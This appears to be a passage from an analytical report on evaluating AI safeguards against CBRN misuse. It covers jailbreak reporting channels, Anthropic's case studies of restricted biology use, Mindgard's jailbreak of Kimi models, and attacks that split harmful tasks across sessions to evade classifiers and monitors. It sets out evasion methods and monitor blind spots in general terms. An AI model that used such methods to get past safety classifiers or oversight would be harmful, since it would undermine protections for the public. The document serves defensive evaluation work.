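A severity score can't replace the pass or fail result. Suppose a trusted tester spends three months developing a jailbreak that answers all eight sourdough questions, and tells only the developer. The jailbreak would score high on breadth but low on discoverability, so it would be sensible to fix a public jailbreak first. But that score shouldn't be used to argue that the classifier still meets a requirement to withstand three months of work.

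### How outsiders report a jailbreak

A developer can only triage the reports it receives, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers often have no safe way to submit one. OpenAI and Anthropic accept CBRN jailbreaks through their bounty programmes, but researchers must be admitted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they can't see the rubric the company uses to grade their reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

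In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Google says that fixing such problems requires long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that they could flag a single answer but had no way to describe a method. They also dispute that fixes take so long, because a few examples can sometimes be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. The Fable 5 patch partly supports both sides, since Anthropic blocked the reported technique within weeks but with more false positives.

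Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks is more open. Anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies and publish the finding at a time coordinated with Anthropic, though the channel pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want CBRN reporting to be similarly open. They accept that non-disclosure agreements should keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but would let researchers inform governments and other developers, and describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want developers to publish their grading rubrics and allow appeals to an independent expert.

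A longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected company at once and publish how long fixes take. Computer security has had a similar body, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers at several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

Both writers have a stake in the outcome, since they find jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI. Their proposal still seems better than permanent silence, which prevents a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. It is hard to decide when a CBRN jailbreak is fixed. If the patch stops only the reported wording, even a general description could help someone find a variant, so the waiting period should end only after the developer has tested variants. For models that people can download and run, the developer may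 be unable to fix the copies already in use.

Evaluators should also be careful with claims that nobody has reported a universal jailbreak since release. If outsiders had no usable way to report one, or refused to sign the agreement, the absence of reports is weak evidence that no such jailbreak exists.

### Five biology cases from real use

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. The company doesn't claim that any of them intended harm, and it withheld the names of the institutions and countries. All five cases involved people whom Anthropic's rules barred from using Claude because of their location.

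In the first case, the classifier blocked every request for help with a grant application for work to make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated anyway and found that the requests came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists through hidden connections. The platform's developer had set it up to send questions to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

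In the second case, a researcher planning bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which gave mostly clerical help with analysis and planning. In the third, a reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the application was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

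The last two cases involved computer-aided toxin design, largely for medical purposes. The classifier let most of this work through, as intended, because Anthropic had built it to keep novices from making known weapons, and these users were professionals studying new compounds.

Several common test assumptions don't describe these users, though none of this disproves the claim Anthropic tested about its classifiers. A red team attacks one model, but these researchers could switch to an older Claude model or another company's. An evaluator should therefore ask what an attacker could get from the developer's other models, not just test the newest one. A reseller's account can mix the work of a dozen people, whereas a red team's account usually belongs to one. A safety case that assumes each ban delays an attacker by several days should use evidence from real bans, such as the operator who returned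 within days under new identities.

The users were also working scientists, whereas the bounty programmes and safety cases mostly concern novices. A successful test against novices therefore shouldn't reassure anyone about state-supported researchers. Testing for novices should still continue. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who considered AI's main threat to be that it lowers the barrier for less-skilled groups and states.

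Anthropic concludes from the first two cases that its classifiers reliably protect the subjects they were designed for. This evidence is limited because Anthropic can describe only what it detected. The first case came to its attention because of a block. A jailbreak that got past the classifier without triggering an alert would be much less likely to appear in the report, and some of the platform's traffic went through services that keep no data. Anthropic also chose the cases for being notable, so they can't be used to estimate how common such use is. A separate review of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

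Anthropic's broader conclusion is better supported. When the same request can serve a medical or a harmful purpose, a classifier that reads only the text can't reliably distinguish the two, however well it resists jailbreaks. Anthropic therefore wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users. A developer that does this also has to test the vetting.

### Mindgard's findings on Kimi

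Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found in July 2026 that it could jailbreak two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. The models then explained how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations. Mindgard's founder told the BBC that a jailbroken model would discuss any topic and even suggest other harmful ones (Vallance, 2026, *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*). Moonshot was still conducting an internal review at the end of September. If it learned of the problem in July, its response had by then taken longer than the one month that Clymer and colleagues' argument depends on.

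Mindgard's finding comes from a test by researchers, so it shows what an attacker could do but isn't evidence of actual misuse. Evaluators also need to check the quality of the answers. But a list of target questions might have missed part of the problem, because a model that volunteers dangerous suggestions can help a novice who doesn't know what to ask.

Mindgard also warned that the weakness in K2.6 could let attackers run their own code on Moonshot's computers, according to Monitor's *Kitajska umetna inteligenca dala navodila za izdelavo biološkega orožja* (2026), a Slovenian news report. An evaluator who graded only the text of the replies would not have tested for this. If a product gives its model tools, the red team needs access to the same tools.

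A newer Kimi model had a similar gap between plain requests and attacks. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but up to 99.4% under one fixed attack. The two teams tested different models, so the result doesn't show that Moonshot failed to fix what Mindgard reported. It does show that K3.1 Pro's near-perfect refusal of plain requests was almost no evidence of its robustness to attacks.

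### Misuse spread over many requests

Most of the tests in earlier sections grade one exchange or conversation at a time, but a real misuse project can be spread across many. Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for conventional rockets. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group divided the work among sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. In another case, a buyer for Russian defence customers sent requests that each looked like routine office work.

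In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much attackers gain by splitting a task into several innocent-looking requests. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak models usually got wrong and safety-trained models usually refused. Attackers who asked GPT-5 directly got the right answer 1.3% of the time, and the best ordinary jailbreak reached 18.7%. Splitting the task raised this to 50.6%. The advantage was largest for well-protected models, but against Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary jailbreaks worked slightly better.

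Answering multiple-choice questions is far easier than completing a weapons project, and some correct answers will have been guesses. The result still shows that a classifier can block nearly every openly harmful request while an attacker gets much of the same information in pieces.

When misuse is spread across several requests, each request is hard to detect on its own. Brown and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, an openly available filter, on pairs of requests, one from a harmful task and one from a harmless task. It gave the harmful request the higher score 71% of the time for jailbreaks and 60% of the time for spread-out misuse, compared with 50% for guessing. Training the filter on the same kinds of attack raised these figures to 89% and 76%.

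They then kept a record of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge them together. The score for spread-out misuse rose from 71% to 86% with a larger model as the judge, but only from 76% to 79% with the smaller filter. A large amount of harmless traffic from the same user still caused many more false alarms. The method also assumes that the developer can link all of a person's requests, which the resellers in Anthropic's cases made difficult.

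False alarms are a serious problem at this level because so few accounts are dangerous. Suppose 10 of a million accounts belong to people planning serious harm, and a monitor catches nine of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Reviewers would receive about 1,000 innocent accounts along with the nine. An evaluator should measure how many accounts the monitor flags, how many flagged accounts reviewers can examine, and how often they decide correctly. The evaluator should also report results for professional biologists separately, since their ordinary work is the most likely to look suspicious.

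The time before detection matters as much as the detection rate. It would be misleading to count a monitor as successful if it flags an attacker who has already received 90 of 100 useful answers. The amount of history the monitor reviews also matters. Someone who spreads 100 questions evenly over six months asks only about 17 in any 30 days, so a monitor limited to the last 30 days would never cover the whole project.

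To test such a monitor for the sourdough ban, the evaluator could ask testers to plan a complete loaf over several weeks while also using their accounts for ordinary work. Some would use one account, some several, and some would share an account with people uninterested in baking. The evaluator would mainly measure how many useful answers each tester received before the developer intervened, and how long the tester then took to regain access.
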